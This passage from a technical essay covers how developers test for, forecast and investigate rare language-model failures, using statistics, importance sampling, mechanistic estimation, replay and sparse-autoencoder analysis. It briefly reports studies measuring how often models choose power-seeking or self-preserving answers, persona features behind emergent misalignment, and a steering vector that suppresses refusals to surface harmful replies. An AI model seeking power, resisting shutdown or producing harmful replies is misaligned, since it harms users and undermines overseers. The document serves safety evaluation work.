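Hägele and colleagues state that they did not explore the mechanisms behind their results. If interference makes a model give the same wrong answer every time it receives a certain question, the error counts entirely as bias and not as variance, as an error from a learned misconception would.

An error caused by interference can also count as variance. In the last row of the table, the model fails whenever one set of examples comes before the question. If those examples trigger a harmful overlap between features, anyone who has the full input can reproduce the error. Averaged over the ten sets, though, the error-incoherence is 90%. One could compare attempts that used the same examples with attempts that used different ones, but random sampling would still complicate the result. Two attempts at the same prompt contain different text after the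 first token that differs, and only one of them may reach a combination of features that interferes.

Longer reasoning produces more variable errors. Interference could help explain this, but so could random sampling, because longer reasoning gives it more chances to produce an unlucky result.

A sample of thirty attempts has only a 26% chance of including a behaviour that occurs one time in a hundred, and about a 0.003% chance of including one that occurs one time in a million. The study therefore describes errors that these models made fairly often, and its split between bias and variance may not apply to the much rarer failures of a deployed service.

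## How many tests it takes to find or rule out a rare failure

If failures occur at random, a short calculation gives the number of tests a developer needs to find a failure of a given rarity.

### The rule of three

Suppose each test fails independently with probability $p$. The chance that all $n$ tests pass is $(1-p)^n$, which is close to $e^{-pn}$ when $p$ is small. This chance drops to 5% when $pn = \ln 20$, or about 3. A developer who runs $n$ tests without a failure can therefore conclude with 95% confidence that

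$$p \le \frac{3}{n}.$$

Statisticians call this the rule of three. It also gives the number of tests needed to find a failure that occurs at rate $p$, because $3/p$ tests have a 95% chance of producing at least one.

| Failure rate | Tests needed | Failures per billion queries |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 1,000,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 100,000 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 300,000 | 10,000 |
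| 1 in 1 million | 3 million | 1,000 |
| 1 in 10 million | 30 million | 100 |
| 1 in 100 million | 300 million | 10 |
| 1 in 1 billion | 3 billion | 1 |

After a million tests without a failure, the failure rate could still be three in a million. At 2.5 billion messages a day, that would mean 7,500 failures daily. If one of the million tests fails, the upper bound rises to about 4.7 in a million.

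Aviation engineers faced the same problem decades ago. They commonly require a critical system to have less than one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours, or about 114,000 years. Butler and Finelli argued in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993) that no realistic amount of testing could establish such a rate. Running several separately written programs and comparing their results doesn't solve the problem, because testing can't show that the programs fail independently either.

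Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, considered what a record of success implies about the future. Without other evidence, a system that has run for some time without failing has only about an even chance of running equally long again. For a model that has passed $n$ tests, suppose every failure rate between 0 and 1 seemed equally plausible beforehand. The chance that the next $m$ queries all succeed is then

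$$\frac{n+1}{n+m+1}.$$

After a million tests, the chance of getting through 2.5 billion queries without a failure is one in 2,500. A developer with good reasons beyond the tests to expect a very low failure rate could be more optimistic.

Language models are easier to test than aircraft in one respect, because a developer can run thousands of copies at once. Three billion replies are only slightly more than ChatGPT writes in a day. Grading the replies is harder than generating them. A grader that misses half of all failures doubles the number of tests needed. One that wrongly flags one good reply in 10,000 would raise 300,000 false alarms in three billion tests, and the developer would have to find about three real failures among them. Strictly speaking, the developer also has to restart the count after any change to the model or its standing instructions.

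### Why similar prompts count for less

The rule of three assumes that the tests are independent and that test queries resemble those of real users. Many test sets contain many variations on a few ideas. Suppose a developer writes 1,000 templates and fills each with 1,000 different names and numbers. If a failure depends only on features that all versions of a template share, these million prompts count as only 1,000 independent tests. The upper bound on the failure rate is then three in a thousand instead of three in a million.

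Real test sets usually lie between these extremes. For groups of $k$ similar prompts, survey statisticians estimate the effective number of tests as

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1+(k-1)\rho},$$

where $\rho$ is the correlation between the results of two prompts in the same group. In the example, a correlation of 0.01 reduces the million tests to about 91,000, and a correlation of 0.1 reduces them to about 9,900. The formula describes how precisely the tests measure a failure rate, so it is only a rough guide to the chance of missing a failure altogether. For interference errors, $\rho$ is unknown. It would be high if a failing query still failed after small changes in wording, and low if those changes removed the failure.

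### Forecasting from the riskiest queries

A developer can get more information from each query by measuring how likely it is to cause a failure. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) uses the elicitation probability, which is the probability that a fixed query produces a given behaviour when the output is sampled. A query that leads to a harmful reply once in 10,000 attempts will almost certainly pass a single test, but its elicitation probability shows that it is riskier than a query that never leads to a harmful reply.

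The method uses a small set of queries to forecast the highest elicitation probability in a much larger set:

1. Measure the elicitation probability $p$ of every query in the small set.
2. Convert each one into a score, $\psi = -\ln(-\ln p)$, which rises as $p$ rises.
3. Take the ten highest scores and plot each against the logarithm of the share of queries that score at least as high.
4. Fit a straight line through these ten points and extend it to rarer queries.

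If the points lie on a straight line, $-\ln p$ for the worst query shrinks by the same factor each time the number of queries grows tenfold. Suppose the worst of 100 queries has an elicitation probability of $10^{-6}$ and the worst of 1,000 has one of $10^{-4}$. The size of the exponent has shrunk by a third, from 6 to 4, and should shrink by another third with each further tenfold increase. This gives a forecast of about 0.2% for the worst of 10,000 queries, 1.7% for the worst of 100,000 and 6.5% for the worst of a million.

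The straight line comes from extreme value theory, the statistics of the largest of many random values. Under fairly general conditions, the distribution of the maximum approaches one of three shapes, and one of these, the Gumbel distribution, gives a straight line on this plot. Jones and colleagues chose it partly by analogy with how regularly language models improve with more training, so the main support for the choice is that the forecasts often worked.

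The main experiments used 100,000 generated queries about each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They usually measured the probability that a model would reply with one particular harmful sentence, which takes only one run of the model per query. The models were Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and the base versions of both.

Forecasts that used 900 queries to predict the worst of 90,000 were within a factor of ten of the true value 86% of the time. Across all the combinations of sizes tested, 72% of forecasts were that close. The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, so the other 28% must have been off by more than three orders of magnitude on average. A simpler method, which fitted a normal curve to all the scores, had an average error of 2.4 orders of magnitude. It also underestimated the risk in 72% of cases, compared with 34% for the straight line.

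Jones and colleagues also sampled full replies from Claude 3.5 Haiku and checked them for a keyword, which is closer to what a developer wants to know. In this smaller test, the forecasts for the worst query were off by a factor of about 1.5 on average. In another experiment, they forecast how often the model's standing instructions would lead it to choose power-seeking or self-preserving answers to multiple-choice questions. The average error was about one order of magnitude, compared with four for forecasts from the normal curve.

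The forecasts covered at most a thousandfold increase in the number of queries. A day of ChatGPT traffic is more than a million times larger than a test of 1,000 queries. Jones and colleagues expect the method to extend to such volumes, but that would work only if no new cause of failure, such as interference, becomes important among the rarer queries.

### Isolated and graded errors

Whether the method would reveal the risk of interference errors depends on how the model behaves on queries similar to the ones that trigger them. An error may be isolated, meaning that it is nearly certain on a few inputs and practically absent on similar ones, or graded, meaning that it becomes steadily more likely as an input approaches the combination of features that causes it.

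Suppose the interference on an absent feature varies between queries with a standard deviation of 0.1, as in the earlier example. One query in a million has enough interference to give the wrong answer at least half the time. Below that level, each step down in interference divides the odds of the wrong answer by about 2.7. The error is graded if the step is large and close to isolated if it is small. The forecasts in the table come from a straight line through the typical worst of 100 queries and the typical worst of 1,000.

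| Step | Worst of 1,000 queries | Forecast for the worst of a million | True value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1 in 29 | 33% | 50% |
| 0.02 | 1 in 4,100 | 7% | 50% |
| 0.005 | 4 in $10^{15}$ | 1 in 44,000 | 50% |

With a step of 0.05, about one query in 2,000 fails overall, so ordinary testing would find the problem. Forecasting is most useful with a step of 0.02, where only about one query in 200,000 fails. A thousand single tests would almost certainly all pass, but the forecast gives a clear warning. With a step of 0.005, the probabilities are too small to detect by repeated sampling, and even a developer who could calculate them exactly would get a forecast about 20,000 times too low.

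A badly placed pair of feature directions could cause an even more isolated error. Suppose one query in a million activates both features and fails 90% of the time, while the pair has no effect on any other query. An evaluation with 1,000 queries has a one in a thousand chance of including such a query. If it doesn't include one, the pair has no effect on the ten highest scores, so the line through them can't predict these failures. At 2.5 billion queries a day, the service would still have 2,250 failures daily.

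Nobody has measured whether interference errors are usually isolated or graded, and the indirect evidence is mixed. Output changed abruptly in the perturbation experiments, which suggests isolated errors. But Janiak and colleagues found a steady change between similar meanings, and TaxiGPT's illegal moves rose gradually with distance from the destination. Both findings suggest graded errors.

A direct test would start from a confirmed interference error, change the input a little at a time, and measure the elicitation probability at each step. TaxiGPT would be a good first model to test, because researchers can recognise both the internal error and the illegal move.

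### Making rare outputs common

Measuring an elicitation probability of one in 10,000 by plain sampling takes tens of thousands of replies to a single query. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, reduce this number with importance sampling. They sample replies from an altered model that produces harmful replies more often, then correct for the alteration. If $p(x)$ is the probability of reply $x$ under the original model, $q(x)$ its probability under the altered one, and $h(x)$ is 1 for a harmful reply and 0 otherwise, the estimate from $k$ replies is

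$$\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\frac{p(x_i)}{q(x_i)}\,h(x_i).$$

Suppose the original model gives a harmful reply once in 10,000 attempts and the altered model does so in half of its attempts. If the alteration makes every harmful reply 5,000 times as likely, each one counts as 1/5,000. Among 500 replies from the altered model, about 250 are harmful, so the estimate for the original model is $250/5{,}000/500$, or one in 10,000, with a random error of about 4%. With 500 replies from the original model, the developer would have a 95% chance of seeing no harmful replies.

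Angell and colleagues build the altered model by adding a vector to the residual stream that makes the model less likely to refuse. If the vector were too large, the altered model would produce harmful replies that the original model would hardly ever write, which are of little use for estimating the original's risk. They therefore mix the two models' token probabilities, or switch to the original model after the first few tokens. They choose the settings using a tenth of the queries.

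In a test on 313 harmful requests that used no tricks to get around the model's safety training, estimates from importance sampling generally matched those from plain sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer replies. The method also worked for flattery and made-up facts in replies to harmless questions.

Plain sampling alone found harmful replies that testing one reply per request can miss. The table gives the share of requests with at least one harmful reply, first when the model always chose its most likely next token and then after 10,000 random samples per request.

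| Model | One reply | 10,000 samples |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

An AI model graded the replies, and its mistakes could account for part of the increase. If it wrongly flagged one harmless reply in 10,000, a request with no harmful replies would have a 63% chance of at least one false alarm. The Olmo result suggests a lower rate, because only 17.9% of requests were flagged. If false alarms were equally likely on every request, a rate above about two in 100,000 would have produced more flagged requests than that. At that rate, false alarms could explain at most about 18 percentage points of Llama-3.1-8B's 74%, though the grader may make different mistakes on different models' replies.

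The method makes rare replies to a given query common, but one of its weaknesses for interference errors is that it doesn't search for rare queries. If only one query in a billion activates the harmful combination, the developer must already have that query to measure its risk.

Second, a model altered to comply with harmful requests may be no more likely than the original to give the wrong dose of a painkiller for a parrot, and could even be less likely. Suppose the original model makes this mistake once in 1,000 replies and the altered one makes it once in a million. A developer who samples 1,000 replies from the altered model then has a 99.9% chance of seeing no mistake and estimating the risk as zero. If one mistake does appear, it gets a weight of 1,000, so the estimate is 100%. The estimates average out to the correct value over many repetitions, but no single estimate is useful.

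To study how much the wording of a request matters, Angell and colleagues also had another model reword 309 of the requests 25 times each, without trying to get around the safety training. For one request about spreading xenophobia, Phi-4's estimated probability of a harmful reply was about one in a million with the original wording and 19% with the riskiest rewording. Testing one wording of a question can therefore reveal little about how a model will respond to others. Importance sampling could still measure the original wording's small probability, so a developer who looked for such small probabilities would have had some reason to try other wordings. The result does not show interference, because safety training could easily be sensitive to wording for other reasons.

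To forecast the risk on new queries, the researchers used 30% of the reworded requests to predict the worst probabilities among the other 70%, and the predictions were good. This is much easier than extrapolating from a thousand queries to a billion, and both groups apparently included rewordings of the same requests.

### Searching for rare inputs

Importance sampling can also make rare inputs common in testing, if the developer can calculate how likely each input is. Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, tried this on transformers with one, two or four layers. The inputs were strings of random tokens, such as hexadecimal characters or English words. For each type of input, they estimated how often the model would choose a particular next token when the true rate was between one in 100,000 and one in a billion. The computing budget allowed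 only about 65,000 runs, so plain sampling would usually have found nothing.

One method measures how strongly each possible input token pushes the model toward the target output, then samples the most influential tokens more often. Another takes a random walk through possible inputs, favouring those that make the target more likely. The walk worked better on the larger models. It is also closer to what a search for interference errors would need, because it can find tokens that affect the output only when they occur together. However, deployed models receive real conversations, whose probabilities are much harder to specify than those of independent random tokens.

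Wu and Hilton also tried to estimate these probabilities without finding any input that produces the target. They recorded the activations just before the output on ordinary inputs and split each into two uncorrelated parts. They then paired every first part with every second part and counted how often the combination would produce the target. With this method, 65,000 inputs give more than four billion combinations. It did better than plain sampling but worse than importance sampling. It could in principle detect a harmful combination of activity that never occurred in the sample if the combination forms at the very end of the network, but it would miss a false activation that requires an unseen combination in an earlier layer.

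### Estimates from inside the network

Wu and Hilton's work is part of a research programme at the Alignment Research Center (ARC) that aims to predict a network's behaviour from its internal workings instead of running it on many inputs. Sometimes an input that causes the failure exists but nobody can find it. ARC's *Low Probability Estimation in Language Models* gives the example of a network that computes a cryptographic hash, a function that turns any input into a seemingly random string. Finding an input that produces a given string is practically impossible, but estimating that string's probability is easy because all strings are about equally likely.

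The Alignment Research Center's *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks* describes how this could work for dangerous behaviour. Suppose a catastrophe requires 20 features to be active at once, each active on one input in 100. If they are independent, the probability is $(1/100)^{20}$, or $10^{-40}$. The assumption of independence is the weak point. If the first feature is active on one input in 100 and each further feature has a 50% chance of being active when the earlier ones are, the probability is about one in 50 million. The interference calculations also assumed independence, even though related features often occur together.

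ARC proposed estimating the distribution of activations in the first layer and using it to work out the distribution in each later layer. This method can miss relationships between activations. In ARC's example, the first layer computes a complicated yes-or-no property of the input, and the second computes it again and checks whether the two answers agree. They always do, but an estimate that treats the answers as unrelated gives only a 50% chance of agreement. In a real model, the method might treat a piece of information and its backup copy as independent, and so underestimate how often both fail.

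*Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026) shows how to make the approach work for simple networks with random weights. For each layer, the method tracks the average activations, how they vary together, and the main ways their distribution departs from a normal curve. In a network with four hidden layers of 256 neurons, it estimated the probability that an output would exceed a threshold. With about as much computation as 5,695 sample runs, its typical error was below 30% for probabilities around one in 570,000. Plain sampling with the same amount of computation would usually find no such event. The method remained better than the alternatives down to probabilities of about one in 57 million.

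The method might also be useful in training. If an estimate of the probability of a rare, very harmful event could guide changes to the weights, training could make the event less likely without an example of it. For interference, this would supply the missing pressure against rare collisions. In a first demonstration, Wu and colleagues trained one very small network to imitate another this way, though slightly less efficiently than with ordinary training.

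The results do not yet apply to trained networks. The Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* explains that training can make particular departures from the normal curve much more important, and that the method has no way to identify which ones to track. A few badly placed feature directions would be such a departure. Even for one trained model with just 432 parameters, matching the accuracy of random sampling would be a major breakthrough, according to the Center's *AlgZoo*.

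The Alignment Research Center's *Competing with sampling* discusses the center's broader conjecture that an estimate based on a system's workings can always do at least as well as random sampling. *On cumulative squared error for mechanistic estimators* (Hilton, Brownlie and colleagues, 2026) reports that a stronger version is very likely false. With random sampling, the squared error after $n$ samples is proportional to $1/n$, so the sum of these errors over all $n$ is infinite. Under the stronger conjecture, some estimate based on the system's workings always makes this sum finite, which requires its error to fall slightly faster than $1/n$.

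Several estimates did have this advantage, including one for the share of solutions to a type of random logic problem. But an internal OpenAI model found a counterexample to a key, stronger version of the conjecture, and the researchers verified it with the proof checker Lean. The counterexample doesn't refute the original conjecture, and Hilton and colleagues consider it only a small setback for that conjecture. They had hoped to use the stronger version as a precise target for AI systems to work on, and they no longer prioritize this research.

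ARC's head, Paul Christiano, gives the programme about a 10% chance of achieving its most ambitious goals before AI makes human researchers obsolete. He notes in *Returning to ARC* that researchers still can't predict from GPT-5.6's internals how often it will solve simple mathematics problems, although they can easily measure this by running the model. They are therefore still far from being able to estimate how often a deployed model will make a one-in-a-billion interference error.

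### What a tester can do

The most direct way to reduce the number of tests is to choose queries that are more likely to cause a failure. Suppose the overall failure rate is one in a billion, and 90% of failures occur on unusual combinations that make up one query in 10,000. Those queries fail at a rate of about one in 110,000, so 330,000 tests of them have a 95% chance of finding a failure, compared with three billion ordinary tests. To estimate the overall rate, the developer multiplies the failure rate among the unusual queries by their share of real traffic. These tests would not find the remaining 10% of failures, which occur on other queries.

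The saving depends on guessing correctly which combinations are risky. Developers could combine topics, languages and tasks that rarely occur together, or pick real queries that activate unusually many features. The compositional interference score could help rank these inputs, though it has been shown to work only for much more frequent errors. Developers could also search directly for inputs that cause failures, but Jones and colleagues warn that this can find failures too rare to ever matter and miss common ones.

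Real conversations also make useful tests. The digest *AI Safety at the Frontier* highlights research in which replaying conversations from live services and simulating deployments gave more accurate measurements of misbehaviour. Replayed conversations include long histories and odd mixtures of subjects that a test writer might not think of, but they can't include combinations that no user has sent yet.

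A staged release, in which only a small share of users get the new model at first, provides many more tests. If the new model received 1% of 2.5 billion daily messages, it would get 175 million in a week. But if users report only one failure in 100, a week without reports counts as only 1.75 million tests, and the failure rate could still be as high as one in 580,000.

Starting with a small release also limits the damage while engineers look for the cause. Suppose the failure rate is one in 10 million and users again report one failure in 100. On average, about 100 failures occur before the first report, which takes 40 days at 1% of traffic or less than half a day at full traffic. If engineers then need a week to fix the problem, about 18 more failures occur at 1% of traffic, compared with 1,750 at full traffic.

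For failures rarer than this, the developer has to keep monitoring after release. An automatic monitor can check far more replies than users report, but its false alarms would outnumber real failures. If it wrongly flagged one reply in 100,000, it would raise 25,000 false alarms a day at full traffic, compared with 250 real failures at a rate of one in 10 million. Developers could rerun each flagged query several times with its complete original input. If the same wrong answer keeps coming back, it probably wasn't a one-off result of random sampling, and a few small changes to the input would show whether similar queries fail too.

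## Investigating a single rare failure

When a service produces one strange answer, an investigator can narrow down the cause in stages. They can save everything that went into the answer, replay the request, change it slightly, and finally edit the model's activations. The early steps take little effort and can usually rule out an unlikely random sample or a fault. Telling interference from a learned association requires the later steps, which take more effort and are less reliable.

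### What to save

The investigator first needs the exact tokens of the whole input, from the operator's instructions to the last word the model wrote before the error. A copy of the text may not be enough, because different software can split the same text into different tokens.

The record should also include the model version, sampling settings, random seed, serving software version, number format, and the type and number of chips. A company may run one model on several kinds of chip. Willison, in *Anthropic*, quotes a statement in which Anthropic lists Amazon's Trainium, Nvidia's GPUs and Google's TPUs, each of which needs its own optimisations.

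It also helps to save the probability the model gave to each token it chose. These probabilities can vary between runs even when the text stays the same (*Beyond Reproducibility*, 2026). If the saved probability of the wrong token matches its probability in a later replay, the original computation probably ran correctly.

### Replaying the reply

Many servers choose a token by adding random noise to each token's score and taking the highest total. Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues (2025), in *DiFR*, write the chosen token as

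$$\arg\max_i\,(\ell_i + T g_i),$$

where $\ell_i$ is the score of token $i$, $T$ is the temperature (the setting that controls randomness) and $g_i$ is noise generated from the seed. Suppose the right dose of a drug has a score of 10, the wrong dose has a score of 4, and the temperature is 1. The wrong dose then wins about one draw in 400. But a replay with the original seed generates the same noise, so the wrong dose wins again, and an ordinary sampling accident looks perfectly reproducible. The investigator therefore needs the original seed to check that the software chose the token correctly, and new seeds to find out how likely the error was.

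The investigator can feed the model the saved tokens up to the error and read the probability of the wrong token, rather than have the model generate the whole reply again. This takes a single forward pass and prevents the replay from diverging at an earlier token.

Karvonen and colleagues developed seeded replay to check whether a company is running a model as advertised. When the model was run as advertised, more than 98% of tokens matched. A 400-token reply could therefore contain up to eight harmless mismatches, and the wrong dose could be one of them. The size of a mismatch is more informative. If the original token's total is only slightly below the winning token's, rounding can explain the difference. If the total is far below, the software probably did not follow its own sampling rule.

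A single reply is too short for the method to reveal subtle faults. It needed about 300 tokens to detect 4-bit compression of the model's weights, and roughly 1,000 to 5,000 to detect compression of the stored attention data alone. Karvonen and colleagues also propose saving a fingerprint of the activations, which consists of a few numbers per token computed by a random projection. With fingerprints, two tokens were enough to detect the 4-bit compression. Fingerprints might also help detect a chip error that occurs only once, because the saved fingerprint would differ from the one in a healthy replay. The tests covered wrong settings and simulated software bugs, not faulty chips, so this use is unproven.

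### Why temperature zero does not guarantee the same answer

At temperature zero, the server always takes the token with the highest score. The answer can still change between runs because computers round after each addition, so the result depends on the order of the additions, which can vary. Adding $0.1 + 10^{20} - 10^{20}$ from left to right gives 0, while cancelling the two large numbers first gives 0.1.

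A server's software splits up long sums differently for different batch sizes to keep the chip busy. The scores for one person's request therefore depend slightly on how many other requests the server processes with it.

Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* reports a 2025 test of how much this matters. The researchers sent the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" to a large Qwen3 model 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 different replies. All 1,000 replies were identical for the first 102 tokens. They then differed on Feynman's birthplace, with 992 giving "Queens, New York" and eight giving "New York City". When the researchers made the order of additions independent of the batch size, all 1,000 replies were identical throughout.

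Thinking Machines Lab found that repeating the same matrix multiplication on the same chip gave exactly the same result every time. This suggests that identical requests can get different outputs because the batch of requests processed together changes, not because parallel processors finish in an unpredictable order, as is commonly claimed. *The Token Not Taken* (2026) adopts this account. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) mentions that some models also vary because of reused intermediate results and mixture-of-experts designs, which send each token through only some parts of the network. In its fixed-seed queries to OpenAI's service, differences were sparse and concentrated at a few token positions.

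Different hardware has a similar effect. In *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025) ran four small models at temperature zero on 12 combinations of chip type, number of chips and batch size. One reasoning model's answers diverged on over 90% of the problems in a mathematics benchmark with the usual 16-bit numbers, but on only 2.2% with 32-bit numbers. All the chips were presumably healthy, so a different answer on another chip is weak evidence of a hardware fault.

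Rounding usually changes the answer only when two tokens are almost tied, and interference could create such a tie. Suppose a false activation raises the wrong dose from a negligible probability to nearly the same probability as the right one. The error would then appear and disappear as the server's load changed, even though it came almost entirely from the weights and the input. An investigator should therefore compare the two tokens' probabilities, not just count how often the wrong token appears.

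Replaying the failure in 32-bit arithmetic removes most of the rounding. Yuan and colleagues say this takes twice the memory and time, which is too much for many live services but trivial for one incident.

### What each cause predicts

The table gives the typical pattern for each cause. The replays use new random seeds.

| Cause | Exact context, replayed many times | Other hardware | Small changes of wording | Inside the network |
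|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interference | The wrong answer stays unusually likely | Same, apart from rounding | Error stops if a change removes one of the interfering features | A feature is active without its usual content |
| Learned association | The wrong answer stays unusually likely | Same, apart from rounding | Error usually survives and also affects related questions | The active features fit the text or its usual associations |
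| Sampling accident | The wrong answer is rare | Equally rare | Still rare | Nothing unusual |
| Software fault | Depends on the version, settings or batch | May occur on only one platform | Meaning seldom matters, but length may | Activations or token choice differ from those of a correct program |
| Hardware fault | Recurs, if at all, only on the faulty machine | Disappears | Meaning seldom matters | Activations differ from those on a healthy machine |

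The replays cannot distinguish interference from a learned association, because both are fixed in the weights. Rewording the prompt helps, but a learned association can also appear only with certain wordings. For example, a model may have learned a false claim from one badly written web page and repeat it only when a question resembles that page.

Software faults are the least predictable. If engineers have since fixed the bug, replaying even a perfect record on the current system will produce a correct answer, so the investigator also needs the old software. One of Anthropic's 2025 bugs behaved differently when engineers turned on debugging tools.

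Difficulty reproducing a failure is weak evidence about its cause, because most reports lack the full context. Suppose a colleague retypes only the user's last question. An interference error that depends on the earlier conversation might fail to reappear 95% of the time, while a one-in-a-million sampling accident might fail to reappear almost 100% of the time. These figures are invented, but when the probabilities are this close, a failed attempt barely favours one explanation over the other.

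The exact context makes the same test far more useful. If the error recurs in all 20 replays with new seeds, its true rate is at least 86% with 95% confidence, which rules out an unlikely draw. If it never recurs, its rate is probably below 14%. Interference could still have raised that rate from one in a billion to one in fifty, so the probability of the wrong token is again more informative.

### Removing the suspected feature

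If the error recurs in the replays, the investigator can look for a feature that is active just before the wrong token even though nothing in the text would normally activate it. The investigator can list candidates with a sparse autoencoder and use attribution methods to estimate how much each one contributed to the output. *Debugging misaligned completions with sparse-autoencoder latent attribution* (Dupre la Tour and Mossing, 2025) describes how OpenAI researchers use this combination on bad answers. Their earlier method compared a model before and after harmful training, which isn't possible for a single rare failure because the same weights produced both the good answers and the bad one.

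The next step is to remove the suspected feature and see whether the failure stops. If its direction overlaps with that of a feature that should be active, subtracting all of it would also weaken the correct signal. Let $h$ be the activation minus its usual average, $u$ the suspected direction and $t$ the correct one, both of length 1. The investigator can remove only the part of $u$ that is perpendicular to $t$:

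$$\hat u = \frac{u - \langle u,t\rangle\, t}{\lVert u - \langle u,t\rangle\, t\rVert}, \qquad h' = h - \langle h,\hat u\rangle\, \hat u .$$

The readout for $t$ stays the same. Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026) used this edit on TaxiGPT in *World Modeling in Transformers*. It removed 55% of the probability of illegal moves in the failures they call fatal slips.

An edit can also stop a failure just by disturbing a delicate calculation. The investigator therefore needs to compare it with control edits of the same size along other directions. Entirely random directions make a weak control, because language models suppress random disturbances better than most others. Beckmann and colleagues made a fairer comparison by choosing random directions within the part of the activation space that represents the taxi's position. In a language model, the investigator could use the directions of other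 active features.

Testing many candidate features makes a false positive more likely. If none of 50 features has any special effect, each has a 1% chance of beating 99 random edits, so there is a 39% chance that at least one does. The investigator can reduce this risk by using reworded versions of the query that also trigger the failure to choose one candidate, then testing it once on the original query.

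Even a clearly successful removal test shows only that the feature helped cause the error, not that interference activated the feature. OpenAI's *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment* describes features for misaligned personas that became more active in GPT-4o after training on bad advice and contributed to its misbehaviour. Those features would pass a removal test, but the model had learned to use them during that training.

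To make a case for interference, the investigator also has to find out what activated the feature. One way is to calculate how much each earlier feature contributed, then block those connections one at a time on ordinary text. If blocking a connection makes predictions worse, the connection is useful, so it is a learned association. If predictions stay the same or improve, it fits the definition of an interference weight. A connection that matters on one token in a million would matter only about 100 times in 100 million tokens of ordinary text, so the test should concentrate on texts in which the earlier feature is active.

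### Why sparse autoencoders are weak evidence

This procedure relies on the autoencoder's list of active features, which is incomplete. Shi and colleagues collect measurements of what such tools miss. Autoencoders for Claude 3 Sonnet left up to 35% of the variation in the model's activations unexplained. In a study of Claude 3.5 Haiku, a related method gave its developers a satisfying explanation for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Someone investigating an incident can't move on to another prompt when the method fails, as researchers studying a model in general can.

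The missing part may also be the part that most affects the model's answers. Shi and colleagues describe an experiment in which one component accounted for only 6% to 7% of the variation in a concept's representation. Replacing that component with another concept's brought the other concept into the model's top five answers in 59% of trials, compared with 5% when they replaced everything except that component.

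Autoencoders are especially poor at finding rare features, which are the most likely causes of a rare failure. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) tested four types of autoencoder on artificial activations made from 3,200 known features in 100 dimensions, with about 20 active at a time. Some features were active on one input in 16 and others on only about one in 300,000. Each autoencoder explained 71% of the variation, but three recovered only 7% to 9% of the features and the fourth recovered 43%. Nearly all the recovered features were among the most frequent.

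On real language models, Korznikov and colleagues compared ordinary autoencoders with versions in which they fixed or constrained some parts at random values. The restricted versions scored almost as well on standard tests. For example, on a test of how well a language model can predict when a feature is active from a description of it, they scored 0.87 and the ordinary autoencoders scored 0.90. A good score is therefore weak evidence that an autoencoder has found the features a model uses. However, Shi and colleagues note that a more demanding test, which requires precise control of a model's behaviour on one task, clearly favours trained autoencoders. The artificial features also had independent random directions, unlike those in a real model.

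Some known faults could be mistaken for interference:

- An autoencoder with too few features may merge two that often occur together, such as "children" and "medicine". A text about medicine for animals then appears to activate "children" for no reason.
- A general feature may fall silent when a more specific one takes over. One autoencoder feature responded to words beginning with S but not to "short", which had a feature of its own. An investigator might conclude that interference had hidden the missing feature.
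- An autoencoder may split one feature into many. Removing one piece might then leave the failure in place and clear the real culprit.

Feature descriptions are another weak point. In an older study that Shi and colleagues discuss, people looked at the sentences that most strongly activated single coordinates of a language model. They found a pattern in 80% of cases, but also in 82% of cases for random directions. Finding that a feature was active without its usual content means little if the description of that content is wrong.

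The opposite mistake is to dismiss a real signal as noise. Many researchers suspected that autoencoder features active on a large share of inputs were artefacts of training. Sun and Stolfo (2025), in *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, found that many of them serve a purpose, such as tracking context or position in the text. An investigator who sees such a feature during a failure might call it interference just because its purpose is unclear.

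A sensible compromise is to use the autoencoder only to find a candidate feature, then estimate that feature's direction separately from pairs of contrasting prompts. If removing either the autoencoder's direction or the separately estimated one is enough to stop the failure, the result depends less on one autoencoder's mistakes.

### A hypothetical incident

The following case and its numbers are hypothetical. A vet in Porto reports that a model recommended a child's dose of a painkiller for a parrot. She had asked in Portuguese, at the end of a long conversation that included a price list for pet supplies. Support staff retype her question 200 times and always get the right dose. With her permission, engineers retrieve the saved conversation.

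1. They feed the saved tokens to the model in 32-bit arithmetic. The wrong dose has a probability of 34%, compared with one in five million for the retyped question. The original server had recorded 35%. Sampling picked the dose, but the context had already made it likely.
2. On two other kinds of chip, the probability is between 33% and 35%. Together with the matching record from the original server, this makes a software or hardware fault unlikely.
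3. Rewording the question leaves the probability between 20% and 40%. It falls below 0.1% if the engineers translate the conversation into English, change the parrot to a hamster or delete the price list.
4. One engineer points out that *papagaio*, the Portuguese for parrot, can also mean a kite, so the model may have learned to associate the word with children. With *arara* (macaw) instead, the wrong dose still has a probability of 29%, so the double meaning explains little of the error.
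5. An autoencoder shows a "children's medicine" feature at 80% of its usual strength, although the conversation never mentions children. Removing it lowers the probability of the wrong dose from 34% to 2%, and the right dose takes its place. In 200 control edits of equal size, the probability stays between 25% and 41%. A direction estimated from contrasting prompts gives nearly the same result.
6. The activation of 0.8 comes from four sources: 0.3 from dosing, 0.2 each from Portuguese and birds, and 0.1 from price lists. Blocking the contribution from dosing makes the model worse at ordinary text about children's medicine, so that link is a learned association. Blocking the other three has no measurable cost.

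The engineers record the failure as a probable interference error to which a learned association contributed. They can't be more certain because the three links might have a rare use that their texts didn't include. If replacing *papagaio* had removed the error, they would have attributed the error to the word's double meaning instead, even though every replay and removal test could have given the same result.

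### Logs and privacy

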